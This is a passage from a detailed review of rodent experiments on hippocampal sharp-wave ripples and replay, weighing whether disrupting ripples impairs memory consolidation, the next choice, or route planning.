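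Kovács and colleagues published a conflicting result in the same year. They also used light to silence ripples after mice had explored a new place, and found that the new representations in CA1 survived. A review by Aleman-Zapata and colleagues points to differences in the length of the disruption and in the control stimulation. Length is unlikely to explain the conflict, because Kovács and colleagues silenced ripples for three hours rather than one and should have seen the larger effect. The same review suggests, more plausibly, that Kovács and colleagues happened to measure mainly patterns that stabilise early. They also had only three mice.

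Neither group tested the mice's memory, and no one measured both pattern strength and memory in the same animals. Weaker patterns plausibly mean a weaker memory, and this may be why the rats in the maze experiments learned slowly.

### Learning new pairs within a day

Rats can learn much faster when new facts fit a pattern they already know. Bhattarai and Dragoi (2026), in *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema*, tested whether this rapid learning needs ripples. Their rats first spent six to eight weeks learning six flavour-place pairs. In each trial, the rat tasted a flavour, such as coffee or cherry, and then had to find the arm that held food of that flavour. The experimenters later replaced three or all six of the flavours. The rats had needed about 16 sessions to learn the original pairs, but they learned the new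 ones after about one session and an hour of sleep or rest. They performed close to chance on the new pairs in the first session, then improved sharply on all of them together in the next.

For the disruption experiment, Bhattarai and Dragoi trained four more rats and used two of them. The pulse lasted 0.3 milliseconds and silenced the hippocampus for roughly 100 milliseconds. In the control condition, the pulse came 200 milliseconds after detection. The rats had three sessions with the new pairs in one day and were stimulated during the two rest periods between sessions.

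With delayed pulses, the rats knew the new pairs by the second session, after trying each one three times. When the pulses cut ripples short, the rats had still not learned the pairs by the third session. They improved a little during the second session but lost the gain after the next hour of disruption. Throughout the day they still chose well for the flavours that had not changed, which suggests that the disruption had not made them drowsy, disoriented or uninterested in food. The next day, after a night without stimulation, they did well on the new pairs too.

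The effect is large in practice. The rats learned after one session with delayed pulses, but when their ripples were disrupted they had still not learned by the third session of the day. It is uncertain how general the effect is, because all six disruption experiments and four control experiments used the same two rats. Each rat also had one disruption experiment in which all six flavours changed, while the control experiments never changed more than three. This difference probably matters little, since other rats in the study learned six new pairs as quickly as three.

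### Memory or planning?

There is good evidence that ripples after learning contribute to memory. It comes from experiments in two species, using electrical pulses as well as light to disrupt ripples, with controls that rule out most side effects of the stimulation. But all the disruption took place while the animals were resting or asleep and stopped before they returned to the maze, so any ripples they produced there at the moment of choice were intact.

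Suppressing ripples after learning cannot show whether a rat uses replayed paths to plan. If ripples in sleep strengthen the connections that store where the food is, suppressing them would leave either kind of rat with a poorer memory of the location. A rat that plans every trip by replaying possible routes would then show the same impairment as one that never consults a replayed path.

In the rats whose ripples they left alone, Bhattarai and Dragoi decoded the activity around ripples in the rest period after the first session with new pairs. This activity resembled the firing patterns of the coming session more than those of the session before the flavours changed, and they conclude that the hippocampus was reorganising in a way that guided the later learning. The rats were asleep, so the activity was not a plan for an imminent movement, even though it resembled later firing. It could match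 that firing because it helped to shape it, which would make the activity part of learning, or because both followed from changes that began during the first session. Disrupting ripples does not distinguish between these explanations, since it cuts ripples short whatever they represent. Bhattarai and Dragoi leave the effect of disruption on the reorganisation itself to future work.

The experimenters did find something more like a plan at the moment of choice. Once the rats had learned the new pairs, a decoder could read the correct goal, but not the route to it, from the hippocampus while the rat was still tasting the flavour at the start. This worked only on trials where the rat then went straight to the right arm. Ripple activity was weaker at these moments than when the rats were at the goals, so this signal may not depend on ripples. The experimenters did not interfere with the signal.

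To test whether a rat uses its ripples to choose where to go, experimenters have to disrupt them while it is on the maze. Disrupting ripples there may not have an effect even if disrupting them during sleep does. In *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*, rats still learned which four of eight arms held food when experimenters cut short their waking ripples.

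## Do ripples in waking rats guide the next choice?

Cutting short the ripples of waking rats impaired one kind of choice on a W-shaped track but had no effect in three other maze tasks. All of these experiments used closed-loop disruption with an electrical pulse, so the results probably differ because of how long the rats had to remember something and how well they already knew the rules.

*Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations* (Deceuninck and Kloosterman, 2024) describes several timescales on which a ripple during a pause could affect behaviour. Within seconds, it could help the rat choose its next move. Over seconds to minutes, it could keep a recent event in memory until the rat needs it. Over hours or days, it could strengthen lasting memories, as ripples in sleep appear to do. Only an effect on the next choice would suggest that the rat was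 using replay as a plan.

### The W-shaped track

In *Awake Hippocampal Sharp-Wave Ripples Support Spatial Memory* (2012), Jadhav, Kemere and colleagues put rats on a track about 76 centimetres across, with three parallel arms and a food well at the end of each. The rats received evaporated milk for visiting the arms in the order centre, left, centre, right, and so on. Under the inbound rule, a rat in either outer arm must return to the centre. Under the outbound rule, a rat in the centre arm must go to the outer arm it did not visit last. The inbound rule only requires a rat to know where it is, while the outbound rule also requires it to remember where it has just been.

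While six rats were on the track, the experimenters cut short their ripples with a pulse that ended each one within 25 milliseconds of its start. Four control rats received the same pulse 150 to 200 milliseconds after the equipment detected a ripple, and four more had no implants. All the rats ran two 15-minute sessions a day for eight days.

The disrupted rats learned the outbound rule much more slowly than the controls. The eight control rats were reliably above chance after 11 to 33 outbound trials. Five of the six disrupted rats needed 46 to 92 trials, and the sixth never reached that level. On the last two days, every disrupted rat still did worse than every control rat, which would happen by chance in fewer than 7 out of 10,000 experiments. But the disrupted rats learned the inbound rule about as fast as the controls, in 16 to 40 trials compared with 20 to 39.

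This contrast rules out many side effects, because a rat that was drowsy, in pain or uninterested in milk would have made mistakes in both directions. The groups also had similar running speeds, times at the wells and pulse rates. The disruption did not disturb the place cells either. Jadhav and colleagues compared each cell's firing map in the first and second sessions of a day, and the average correlation was 0.80 in disrupted rats and 0.81 in controls. During rest periods, when the experimenters did not disrupt ripples, cells with overlapping place fields reactivated together as strongly as in controls. The harm therefore seems to come from losing ripples on the track rather than from disrupted consolidation later.

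The outbound rule is also harder. After a week, rats with delayed pulses were right on 80% of outbound trials and 96% of inbound trials, and harder tasks are usually more sensitive to any disturbance. But the delayed pulses silenced the hippocampus for about a tenth of a second, as often as the pulses during ripples did, and the rats that received them did as well as rats with no implants. Difficulty may therefore explain why only outbound choices suffered, but not why they suffered only when the pulses came during ripples.

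### Learning the rule or applying it?

The disrupted rats might have been slow to learn that alternating between the outer arms is rewarded. Or they might have known this but often failed to recall which arm they had just left, or to use that memory to choose the next one. Jadhav and colleagues think ripples help with both learning the rule and applying it. To learn the rule, a rat has to connect a reward with its last two trips, and replay of older trips could help. To apply the rule, it has to link the arm it came from with the arms it could enter next. The researchers suggest that replay supplies both past and possible future paths to areas such as the prefrontal cortex.

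In a small additional test, the experimenters switched three of the delayed-stimulation rats to real disruption on days nine and ten. These rats had learned the rule with their ripples intact, yet each got worse at outbound choices. Their combined outbound accuracy fell from 80% (262 of 327) on days seven and eight to 72% (229 of 317) on days nine and ten, while their inbound accuracy stayed at 96%. Slower learning cannot easily explain a loss in rats that already knew the rule, so the result suggests that ripples help rats apply it.

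The test is too small to settle the matter. The p-value of 0.02 assumes that the 644 trials were independent, but they came from only three rats. No comparison group continued with delayed pulses on days nine and ten. Pooling the two days also hides whether accuracy fell at once or gradually, which would help to distinguish an effect on choice from an effect on learning. The rats lost only eight of their 30 percentage points above chance. If they had been using ripples to help them choose, they must have had a good backup, like the hypothetical chooser C, or got enough information from the first few milliseconds of each ripple, before the pulse arrived.

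In 2019, another group produced the opposite effect by making ripples longer. They gave CA1 neurons a protein that makes them fire in response to light, then followed each ripple with a 100-millisecond flash, which roughly doubled the ripple's length. The track had the same shape and rules, with a 20-second wait in the centre before each outbound trip. Rats with longer ripples made more correct outbound choices, and reached 80% correct in fewer sessions, than rats that received no light or flashes at random delays after a ripple. Their inbound choices did not change. After a week's rest, the experimenters used much shorter flashes to cut ripples off early in five rats that had already trained on the task. Their outbound choices got worse, but their inbound choices did not.

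Part of the benefit of longer ripples did not need days to build up. Rats ran one session in the morning and another in the afternoon, under different conditions, and the benefit was visible when the experimenters compared the same rat's two sessions from a single day. A half-hour session does, however, leave time for some learning. The extra firing in longer ripples came largely from neurons that were usually less active, and those that fired late in a long ripple tended to have place fields in the side arms. A longer ripple may have let the replayed path continue out of the centre arm and into one of the arms the rat had to choose between.

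Other experiments point more towards learning. In *Prioritized experience replays on a hippocampal predictive map for learning*, Igata, Ikegaya and Sasaki (2020) recorded from rats learning a new route to a reward. Replay favoured places connected with the reward, and sometimes traced an efficient path before any rat had taken it. Disrupting ripples made the rats slower to learn, and Igata and colleagues conclude that the hippocampal activity was necessary for stabilising the new behaviour. Although replay of an untried path looks very much like a plan, they do not conclude that the activity was necessary for each choice.

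Waking ripples may matter for learning even when there is no path to plan. In *Disrupting neural activity related to awake-state sharp-wave ripple complexes prevents hippocampal learning* (Nokia, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2012), rabbits learned to blink in response to a signal that ended shortly before a stimulus to the eye. This kind of learning depends on the hippocampus. The experimenters showed the rabbits a bright light between trials, and the rabbits learned especially poorly when the light came just after a ripple. The light left the ripple intact but set off a slower rhythm in the hippocampus, so the result concerns what normally happens just after a ripple. It is weaker evidence about ripples themselves than the experiments that cut them short.

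### Three tasks without an effect

Deceuninck and Kloosterman tried to separate learning the rules of a task from remembering particular places. They began disrupting ripples only after their rats had practised enough to know the rules. The rats still had to memorise new places on every trial or every day, so they could not succeed by relying on what they had learned the day before. There were three tasks, with five rats in each.

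In the non-match task, the experimenters opened four randomly chosen arms of an eight-arm maze, one at a time, and the rat collected a chocolate pellet from each. After a short delay, all eight arms opened, and the rat had to visit the four it had not entered. One wrong visit ended the trial. Within each session, the experimenters randomly interleaved trials with disruption, delayed pulses or no pulses. Disruption covered both halves of the trial, so it could have interfered with memorising the first four arms or with choosing the other four.

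In the match task, four of the eight arms held food all day, and the rat had 25 trials to learn which ones. A rat that made no errors would need only four visits per trial. In the third task, the sequence task, the experimenters removed all but four arms of a twelve-arm maze and rewarded the rat for visiting these four in a set order, which changed daily. They added this task because the W-track also requires rats to remember the order of their visits, while the first two tasks do not. In the match and sequence tasks, each session used a single condition.

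| Task | Measure | Ripples disrupted | Delayed pulses | No pulses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-match | Trials without an error | 68% | 73% | 72% |
| Match | Visits per trial, last ten trials | 4.42 | 4.32 | 4.43 |
| Sequence | Correct visits late in the session | 85% | 87% | 85% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. In the match task, the rats also learned the day's arms about equally fast, after 10.8 trials with disruption, 9.5 with delayed pulses and 9.4 with no pulses. In the non-match task, they were most likely to forget the arms they had visited earliest, but disruption did not make this worse. Disruption also did not make the rats run more slowly or take longer over each visit, as it might have if it had made them less certain where to go.

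Deceuninck and Kloosterman conclude that waking ripples affect neither the next choice nor memory over seconds to minutes. They propose that the effect of ripples accumulates over more than an hour, and that this is why Jadhav and colleagues saw an effect in rats learning a new rule over several days.

### What the null result excludes

A failure to find an effect is informative only if the experiment could have found one. The usual way to check this is a positive control, which here would be a task in which the same disruption impairs the same rats' performance. Deceuninck and Kloosterman did not have one. The nearest substitute is earlier work from their laboratory, in which disrupting ripples after learning with the same method weakened rats' memory for highly rewarded places. That work shows the method can be effective, but not that it worked well enough in these rats while they were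 awake and on a maze.

Deceuninck and Kloosterman's equipment took about 37 milliseconds to detect a ripple. By then, 58% of a typical short ripple had passed, but only a third of a long one. Short ripples, which lasted up to 100 milliseconds, made up about three-quarters of the total. Deceuninck and Kloosterman argue that long ripples contribute most to memory, which agrees with the experiment that lengthened ripples. Their delay was also similar to that in their earlier work on consolidation, where disruption did have an effect. It was longer than in the experiment by Jadhav and colleagues, who ended ripples within 25 milliseconds, although the two laboratories may have measured the start of a ripple differently.

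How much useful replay survives a late pulse depends on which part of the path is replayed first. If replay starts at the rat's position and runs outward, a rat eating at the end of one arm would first replay the way back to the centre, then the next arm. The first third of that replay would contain nothing that could guide the choice between arms, and the pulse would remove the useful part. But some replays start elsewhere or run backwards, and these could represent a destination before the pulse arrived.

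Missed ripples are a smaller concern. The equipment detected a large share of the ripples that a slower, more careful analysis found afterwards, and a threshold-based method is most likely to miss small ones. Small ripples may matter less, at least in sleep. *Large sharp-wave ripples promote hippocampo-cortical memory reactivation and consolidation* reports that only a minority of sleep ripples come with reactivated memories in the hippocampus and the areas it sends signals to, and that large ripples promote this reactivation.

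The number of trials also limits what the experiment could detect. The non-match task had about 150 trials with disruption and a similar number with delayed pulses. If we treat the trials as independent, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 15 percentage points to a gain of 5. This range can't be compared directly with the eight-point loss that Jadhav and colleagues found in the rats they switched, because a non-match trial counts as correct only if the rat makes four correct choices in a row. If the four choices are equally hard and independent, 73% correct trials corresponds to about 92% correct choices. Losing eight points on each choice would then reduce correct trials to 51%, but the rats got 68% correct. The experiment probably rules out an effect on each choice as large as the one on the W-track, but it could have missed a loss of up to about five points per choice.

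The rats might also have had other ways to choose. In the match task they tended to visit the four arms in the same order each time, whether or not the experimenters disrupted their ripples, so they may have been following a routine. The arms in the non-match task changed too often for a routine to work, but a rat could have relied on memory without planning. It could have gone to the entrance of each arm and entered only if the arm did not seem familiar from a minute earlier. A rat that normally planned its visits but could fall back on such a method would behave like chooser C.

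Damage to the hippocampus impairs rats on the match and non-match tasks, and on an alternation task similar to the sequence task, so the hippocampus probably contributes to all three, though not necessarily through ripples. Deceuninck and Kloosterman suggest looking at replay-like sequences that occur outside ripples, for instance while rats are moving or sniffing. They also acknowledge that, after so much practice, the rats may have found an easier strategy that relies mainly on other brain areas.

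Despite these gaps, the non-match result is the most direct evidence here on whether ripples affect the next choice. The experimenters mixed the conditions trial by trial in rats that already knew the rules, so slow learning could not have produced or hidden an effect. If trained rats used ripples to choose, they did not depend on them much in that task.

### Does replay predict the next choice?

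Disruption experiments remove ripples regardless of what they represent. Recordings allow a different test. If rats use replayed paths as plans, the path a rat replays just before a choice should have a consistent, though not necessarily simple, relation to that choice. Deceuninck and Kloosterman list studies in which animals replayed paths they then followed, paths they then avoided, or several available options. Each finding is compatible with planning, so the planning hypothesis is hard to refute by testing for only one kind of match.

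The W-track is poorly suited to such a test because past and future choices are closely connected there. Suppose a rat has just come from the left arm and replays the right one. It could be planning its next trip or remembering the trip before last. The rat will probably go right in either case, so the replay will appear to predict the choice.

Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan for subsequent choice*, used a maze with many more options, so the places a rat had visited usually differed from those it was about to visit. Replay before a choice did not predict where the rat would go. Rats more often replayed places where they had found rewards and places they had not visited for some time. The Simons Foundation's *Hippocampal Replay* (2021), an account of the work for general readers, describes this as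 support for the view that replay serves memory. For example, replaying neglected places might keep a rat's knowledge of them from fading.

This lack of correlation is stronger evidence against planning than an occasional mismatch between a replayed path and a rat's route. A rat may well consider a path and reject it, but if it accepted some replayed paths and rejected others for good reasons, a pattern should emerge over many trials. Still, the lack of correlation does not prove that the rats ignored what they replayed. They could have used it to compare several arms and then chosen by value, which a decoder that reads only position would not capture.

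Pfeiffer and Foster's rats, by contrast, did tend to walk the paths that they had just replayed. These rats had to find a route to a known goal, whereas Gillespie and colleagues' rats had to decide which place to visit, and this difference may matter. Replay might help a rat work out how to get somewhere without helping it decide where to go. This would reconcile the two studies, but both are correlational. In *Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples* (Pfeiffer, 2022), ripple activity rapidly came to represent a newly learned goal, even though place fields did not gather around it, so ripples can at least reflect new information fast enough to be useful.

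Replay may also predict whether a choice will be correct without showing what the choice will be. Ólafsdóttir, Carpenter and Barry (2017), in *Task Demands Predict a Dynamic Switch in the Content of Awake Hippocampal Replay*, recorded from eight rats on a six-metre track shaped like a Z. The rats stopped for food at each of the two corners and had to turn the correct way to earn food at the next stop. The experimenters separated the first and last five seconds of each stop, when they considered a rat "engaged" in the task, from the time in between. They decoded which of the three arms the place cells represented in each burst of activity.

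During engaged periods, 81% of these bursts represented one of the two arms that met at the rat's corner, more than expected by chance. In the middle of a stop, 71% did, which was no more than chance. Before wrong turns, the share during engaged periods fell to 67%, and the preference for nearby arms largely disappeared. A simple classifier predicted whether the next turn would be right or wrong from the represented arm, the direction of travel and the strength of the ripple. It was correct 62.8% of the time, compared with 49.6% with shuffled data.

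The prediction is modest, and it rests on only 90 bursts from engaged periods before wrong turns. With so few bursts, Ólafsdóttir and colleagues could not show that the difference between correct and wrong turns was larger in engaged periods than in the middle of a stop. They also note that a causal link is unproven. Attention, for example, could cause a rat both to replay nearby arms and to turn the right way. The engaged periods included the first seconds after the rat arrived and the last seconds before it left, so some of the activity may have been about the trip it had just completed.

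### Possible explanations

Deceuninck and Kloosterman prefer the explanation that waking ripples support slow learning. A rat new to the W-track has to combine evidence from many trips before it can discover alternation, whereas their rats already knew the rules. Nalluru and colleagues describe a mechanism that would fit this account, in which the hippocampus generates sequences of activity that other circuits learn from much as they would from real experience. Slow learning would also explain why rats replay places that are irrelevant to the next choice. But it explains less well why trained rats got worse on outbound trials when experimenters cut their ripples short, or why longer ripples helped within a single day.

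One version of this account involves habits. A rat can solve the W-track by memorising a series of turns (left, left, right, right), which relies on the striatum, a region beneath the cortex. Deceuninck and Kloosterman suggest that ripples might help rats switch from remembering places to using such a habit. Jadhav and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite, that rats without waking ripples have to rely on a slowly learned habit of turning. Experimenters could test these proposals with occasional trials in which the habitual turn and the remembered place lead to different arms. Control rats should follow the habit more often if ripples help to form it, whereas rats with disrupted ripples should follow it more often if it replaces ripples.

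Ripples might instead stabilise the hippocampal map of the maze. Experimenters tested this in 2017 with five mice, which had to find three water rewards hidden among 177 wells, in new locations each day. They used light to silence a small group of CA1 neurons whenever a ripple occurred at a reward. After the mice had learned the locations and slept for about an hour, the fields of 45% of the silenced place cells had moved so far that they no longer overlapped with the old ones, compared with 30% for cells that the light did not affect. Silencing the cells made no such difference when visible markers showed the mice where to go.

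The mice remembered the rewards as well as usual, perhaps because the light silenced so few cells, so this experiment does not connect a shifting map with worse choices. The connection looks doubtful on the W-track, where rats with disrupted ripples chose badly on outbound trials even though their place fields were stable within each day. Damage to the hippocampus also slows learning of the inbound rule, so a defective map should have harmed inbound choices too. However, Jadhav and colleagues did not compare maps from one day to the next, so they could have missed slower changes.

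Alternatively, ripples may support working memory, the short-term memory of where the rat has just been, only while a task is new, and the cortex might take over once the task is familiar. Deceuninck and Kloosterman raise this possibility themselves, and it explains fairly well why their result conflicts with the W-track results. The three rats that Jadhav and colleagues switched had practised for eight days, while rats in the match task took about 14 days of training on average to reach the required standard. But nobody has said in advance how long a task stays new, so this explanation could fit almost any pattern of results.

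Finally, ripples might carry a plan for the next move. This would explain why trained rats get worse when they lose their ripples and, if returning to the centre requires no planning, why outbound choices suffer and inbound ones do not. It is harder to reconcile with the non-match task, in which disruption on randomly chosen trials had little or no effect, and with the rats whose replay did not predict their choices. Rats could plausibly plan only on some tasks, or only when they have no simpler method, but then waking replay would guide the next choice only in those cases.

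### Disrupting single trials

Most of these accounts predict different results if experimenters disrupt ripples on randomly chosen trials of the alternation task, first while the task is new and again once the rats know it well. Deceuninck and Kloosterman call for trial-specific disruption of this kind.

| What ripples do | Effect while the task is new | Effect once the task is familiar |
|---|---|---|
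| Support slow learning of the rule | Slower improvement on all trials, disrupted or not | None |
| Stabilise the map | Errors on all trials as place fields shift | Little, unless the goals move |
| Support working memory in new tasks | More errors on disrupted trials | None |
| Carry a plan for the next move | More errors on disrupted trials | More errors on disrupted trials |

Timing within a trial also matters, because a ripple at the end of an outer arm could help the rat either store its last visit or choose its next one. Experimenters could reduce this ambiguity by making the rat wait in the centre, as in the experiment that lengthened ripples, and disrupting ripples only during the wait, after the rat has come from one side but before it has chosen the other. Delayed pulses on other randomly chosen trials would serve as the control.

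Such an experiment is feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 72%, experimenters would need about 450 disrupted outbound trials and the same number of control trials. Six rats working at the pace of those that Jadhav and colleagues switched would complete these trials in about three days, or somewhat longer if they had to wait before each choice. Bhattarai and Dragoi's 2026 experiment on flavours and places was not a test of this kind, because they disrupted ripples only while the rats were resting or asleep between sessions.

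If rats that knew the task well made more errors on disrupted trials, slow learning could not be the whole explanation. But a ripple during the wait might carry a memory of the arm the rat came from or a plan for the arm it is about to enter, and losing either could cause the same error. To tell these apart, experimenters would have to decode where each replay was leading and interrupt only those that led to a chosen arm.

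## Is it the content of replay that matters, or only the ripple?

When experimenters cut short every ripple, they remove all the replayed paths, the burst of firing itself, and any lasting changes the burst would have made to connections between neurons. If the rat then chooses badly, the experiment cannot show that a particular path mattered.

Ólafsdóttir and colleagues also suggest that a pulse during a ripple might damage memories the hippocampus already holds, instead of interfering with replay, because CA1 neurons are so active then. Delayed pulses do not rule this out, since they arrive when far fewer cells are firing. Van de Ven and colleagues found that familiar patterns survived, which is some evidence against it.

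### Replay without ripples

Researchers have usually found replay by looking for a ripple or a burst of firing and then decoding it, which misses any replay that happens outside those events. Widloski and Foster (2025), in *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*, looked for replay without requiring either. Their three rats searched for liquid chocolate in an arena 90 centimetres square, under much the same rules as Pfeiffer and Foster's rats but with barriers that moved between sessions. They decoded position continuously during pauses, from up to 295 place cells at once. They counted a stretch of at least 100 milliseconds as replay if the decoded position moved smoothly, travelled far enough and passed a test against shuffled data.

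Depending on how sensitive the test for ripples was, 20% to 24% of the replays that occurred while the rats were drinking contained neither a ripple nor a burst. These replays lasted about 270 milliseconds on average, and a few lasted more than a second. They looked less sharp than replays with ripples, but the difference disappeared when Widloski and Foster compared events with similar numbers of spikes and active cells.

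When replay did come with ripples, the ripples occurred at particular points along the replayed path. Widloski and Foster plotted the strength of the ripple against the location being replayed, and found patches of the arena whose replay reliably coincided with a ripple. They call these patches ripple fields. The ripples occurred there regardless of where the rat was sitting or in which direction the path crossed the patch. Rats with the same arrangement of barriers had similar ripple fields in seven of eight comparisons.

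The ripple fields tended to lie where many place fields overlapped, and did not generally lie near rewards. Widloski and Foster propose that ripples broadcast information about parts of the environment that have changed. In support, they report that bursts were strongest at places represented by cells whose fields had moved since the previous session. The same comparison for ripples was not statistically significant, so the evidence linking ripples to change is weaker than the evidence that ripple fields exist.

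These results weaken the inference from ripple disruption in both directions. If rats choose well without their ripples, as they did in *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*, they may have used replays that the equipment never detected. Suppose that one replay in five has no ripple and that a rat replays four paths in a pause. If the replays are independent, there is a 59% chance that at least one path would survive even if the equipment caught every ripple. Replays without ripples were also more common at the random wells than at Home. A plan would have been most useful at the random wells, because the rat had to find its way Home from them by memory. Widloski and Foster conclude that disruption experiments may have underestimated the effect of replay on behaviour.

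They expect this problem mainly in open spaces, because a replay along a narrow track is almost certain to cross a ripple field. Most of the disruption experiments used mazes with narrow arms, so replay without ripples probably explains only part of the negative results in those experiments.

If rats choose badly when their ripples are disrupted, the loss of the replayed route may not be the reason. Areas that respond to ripples may receive information about a few places instead of a whole path. Widloski and Foster cite prefrontal neurons whose firing during ripples depended on which arm of a Y-shaped maze the hippocampus was replaying, but not on the position within the arm. Disrupting ripples might therefore impair choices by removing a signal about certain places, or a prompt to remember them, rather than by removing the route.

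### Disrupting the replay of one maze

In *Assembly-specific disruption of hippocampal replay leads to selective memory deficit*, Gridchyn, Schönenberger and colleagues (2020) decoded replay as it happened in resting and sleeping rats and interrupted only some of it. Gridchyn's thesis, *Reactivation content is important for consolidation of spatial memory* (2018), describes the experiment in detail.

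Every day, four rats learned which hole held food on each of two round boards. The boards were 120 centimetres across and stood among different landmarks, and the baited hole on each changed daily. The rats had 11 trials on each board, in alternating blocks, and by the second or third trial they usually ran almost straight to the food. They then rested for four hours while the experimenters disrupted replay of one board (the target) and allowed replay of the other (the control).

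The equipment looked for bursts of firing instead of ripples, which let it respond about 17 milliseconds earlier on average. The bursts included 93% of the ripples, but only 36% of the bursts were ripples, so the experiment also covered much activity that ripple detection would have missed. For each burst, the software found the most probable position on each board and compared the two probabilities:

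confidence = ln(p_target / p_control).

In one burst, for example, the best position on the target board had a probability of 0.024, and the best on the control board had 0.014. The natural log of their ratio is 0.54, which favours the target. A 100-millisecond flash of light disturbed the hippocampus unless the result clearly favoured the control board. The software kept adjusting its threshold so that the flash hit about 80% of bursts.

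The rats therefore kept only the fifth of their bursts that most clearly represented the control board, and they probably lost some of that board's replay too. The experiment compares a board that kept some clear replay with one that kept almost none, although *The librarian of memory* (2020), an account by IST Austria, where the group works, describes the disruption more simply as affecting only one board. The flash scrambled the replay without removing all the activity. It suppressed inhibitory neurons as well, and more of the hippocampus's main excitatory cells sped up (732) than slowed down (457).

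After the rest, the rats spent three minutes on each board without food. In 18 of 21 sessions, they spent a larger share of that time near the day's food location on the control board than on the target board. When the food returned, their first route to it was more direct on the control board in 16 sessions. The loss was partial, since their first route on the target board was still better than at the start of the day. The sample was only four rats, but the difference remained significant whichever rat Gridchyn left out of the analysis.

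This is much better evidence for content than the experiments that cut every ripple. The same rat received the same flashes during the same four hours of rest, so stress, poor sleep or a general shortage of ripples should have harmed its memory of both boards. The boards differed in whether the surviving bursts represented them. For memory, then, the experiment passes the test of specific removal, and an account like chooser D, in which the content of a burst doesn't matter, does not explain the result.

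### Storing a memory or finding it

The disruption also affected the place cells. When the rats returned after the rest, the place fields on the target board had changed more since the end of learning than those on the control board. Between the start of learning and the first trial after the rest, 67% of the fields on the control board had moved closer to the food, compared with about half on the target board. But after ten more trials with food, the old map of the target board had returned, and the maps of both boards matched those from before the rest equally well.

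In IST Austria's account, Jozsef Csicsvari, who led the group, concludes that rats need replay to select the right memory at recall, not to stabilise memories. On this view, the rats whose replay was disrupted still had the old map but could not retrieve it until they had relearned the task.

The return of the map fits this account but does not prove it. The food was in the same hole, on a board the rats had known for days, so they might have formed the same map again from scratch. The speed of relearning does not help distinguish these explanations, because the rats had initially needed only a trial or two to learn the location. A stronger test would be to reactivate the target board's cells artificially before the rats returned to it. If the memory was intact but the rats could not retrieve it, they should then find the location without further training.

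The account must also explain why some activity patterns from a new enclosure did not return after ripple disruption in van de Ven and colleagues' mice. Gridchyn suggests that the hippocampus may stabilise the map of a new place differently from the memory of a new goal in a familiar place. Both views concern memory over hours. Gridchyn's software determined only which board a burst represented, and the rats were resting, so the experiment could not show whether a rat about to set off uses the path it has just replayed.

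### Recognising a path in time

Interrupting the replay of one path while a rat is deciding is harder, because the equipment must identify where the path leads before the replay ends. Ciliberti, Michon and Kloosterman (2018), in *Real-time classification of experience-related ensemble spiking patterns for closed-loop applications*, built a system for this and tested it on one rat in a three-arm maze. The system decoded position every 10 milliseconds. It flagged a replay when firing was high, the position estimate was sharp and the last three estimates fell in the same arm.

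The system took about 50 milliseconds on average to recognise a replay, and the median burst lasted 83 milliseconds. Most of the delay came from waiting for enough spikes, since the calculations added only about a millisecond. When the system detected a replay, it identified the correct arm more than 95% of the time. Deciding whether a burst contained replay at all was harder. While the rat was on the maze, the system typically detected 69% of the bursts that a slower analysis classified as replay. By the same standard, about a third of the bursts it flagged on the maze were false alarms, as were about two-thirds of those it flagged during rest.

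These errors matter more before a choice than during sleep. Gridchyn's equipment detected about 14,000 bursts in a session, so a modest bias in which ones it disrupted could add up over four hours. A rat pausing at a fork may produce only a few bursts. If it replays the same path twice and the system has a 69% chance of catching each replay, it will catch both less than half the time. Ciliberti and colleagues sent no pulses to the brain, so their test shows how well such an experiment could select its targets, but not how the rat would behave.

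Rats can also learn to change how often they replay. In *Neurofeedback training can modulate task-relevant memory replay rate in rats*, Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2024) trained four rats to hold their noses in a port until the equipment detected a large ripple, which earned them a tone and food. On other trials, the rats had to wait about as long at a second port, but ripples had no effect on when the food came. The rats then chose one of eight arms, and had to remember which one currently held food.

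Before the food arrived, ripples were about twice as frequent at the feedback port as at the other port. The trained rats had learned to produce ripples more often, not to make them larger. But after eating, they left the port sooner and had fewer ripples there than untrained rats, so the number of ripples over the whole visit was about the same in both groups. Because the training made replay happen earlier without clearly increasing the total before the choice, it is a poor test of whether more replay improves choices.

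The ripples still came with replay of many places, and the feedback did not favour any of them. Gillespie and colleagues changed the electrodes used for detection each day so that a rat could not earn food by repeating one firing pattern. *RealtimeDecoder*, which presents software for decoding position within tens of milliseconds, describes an experiment in which a rat was rewarded when its hippocampus represented a chosen place away from its current position. The experiment tested whether rats can control such representations. If they can, experimenters could make representations of one path more common before a choice, but the rewards would also teach the rat that the place was worth thinking about.

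### Inserting a place

Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, came close to an insertion test in mice moving through a virtual environment. The researchers used a microscope to find place cells that represented places important to a memory task, such as the reward location, and then activated chosen cells with light. Stimulating a small number of them was enough to bias the mice's behaviour in the task.

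The result shows that place cells can influence behaviour. But when an animal is moving, a place cell's firing normally indicates where the animal is now. Stimulating the reward cells may therefore make a mouse behave as if it had already arrived, which requires no plan for getting there. To insert a plan, the experimenters would have to activate many cells in the order of a route, within about a tenth of a second, while the animal was somewhere else. They would then have to see whether it took that route.

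In *Explicit memory creation during sleep demonstrates a causal role of place cells in navigation* (2015), De Lavilléon, Lacroix and colleagues stimulated a sleeping mouse's medial forebrain bundle each time one particular place cell fired spontaneously. Stimulating this tract of fibres is rewarding. According to Gridchyn, the mice came to prefer the area of the cell's place field.

A spike during sleep can therefore still represent a place in a way that affects where the animal goes later. That makes it harder to dismiss sleep activity as noise that only a decoder can interpret. But the experimenters created a new preference by adding value to one place. They did not insert a path or show that mice learn from their own replay without stimulation of a reward pathway.

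### Sequences during running

Hippocampal activity other than replay could also carry a plan. While a rat runs, its hippocampus shows a rhythm of about eight cycles a second, called theta. In each cycle, place cells fire in a brief sequence that typically starts near the rat's position and sweeps ahead of it. These theta sequences occur during movement, so disrupting ripples leaves them largely intact.

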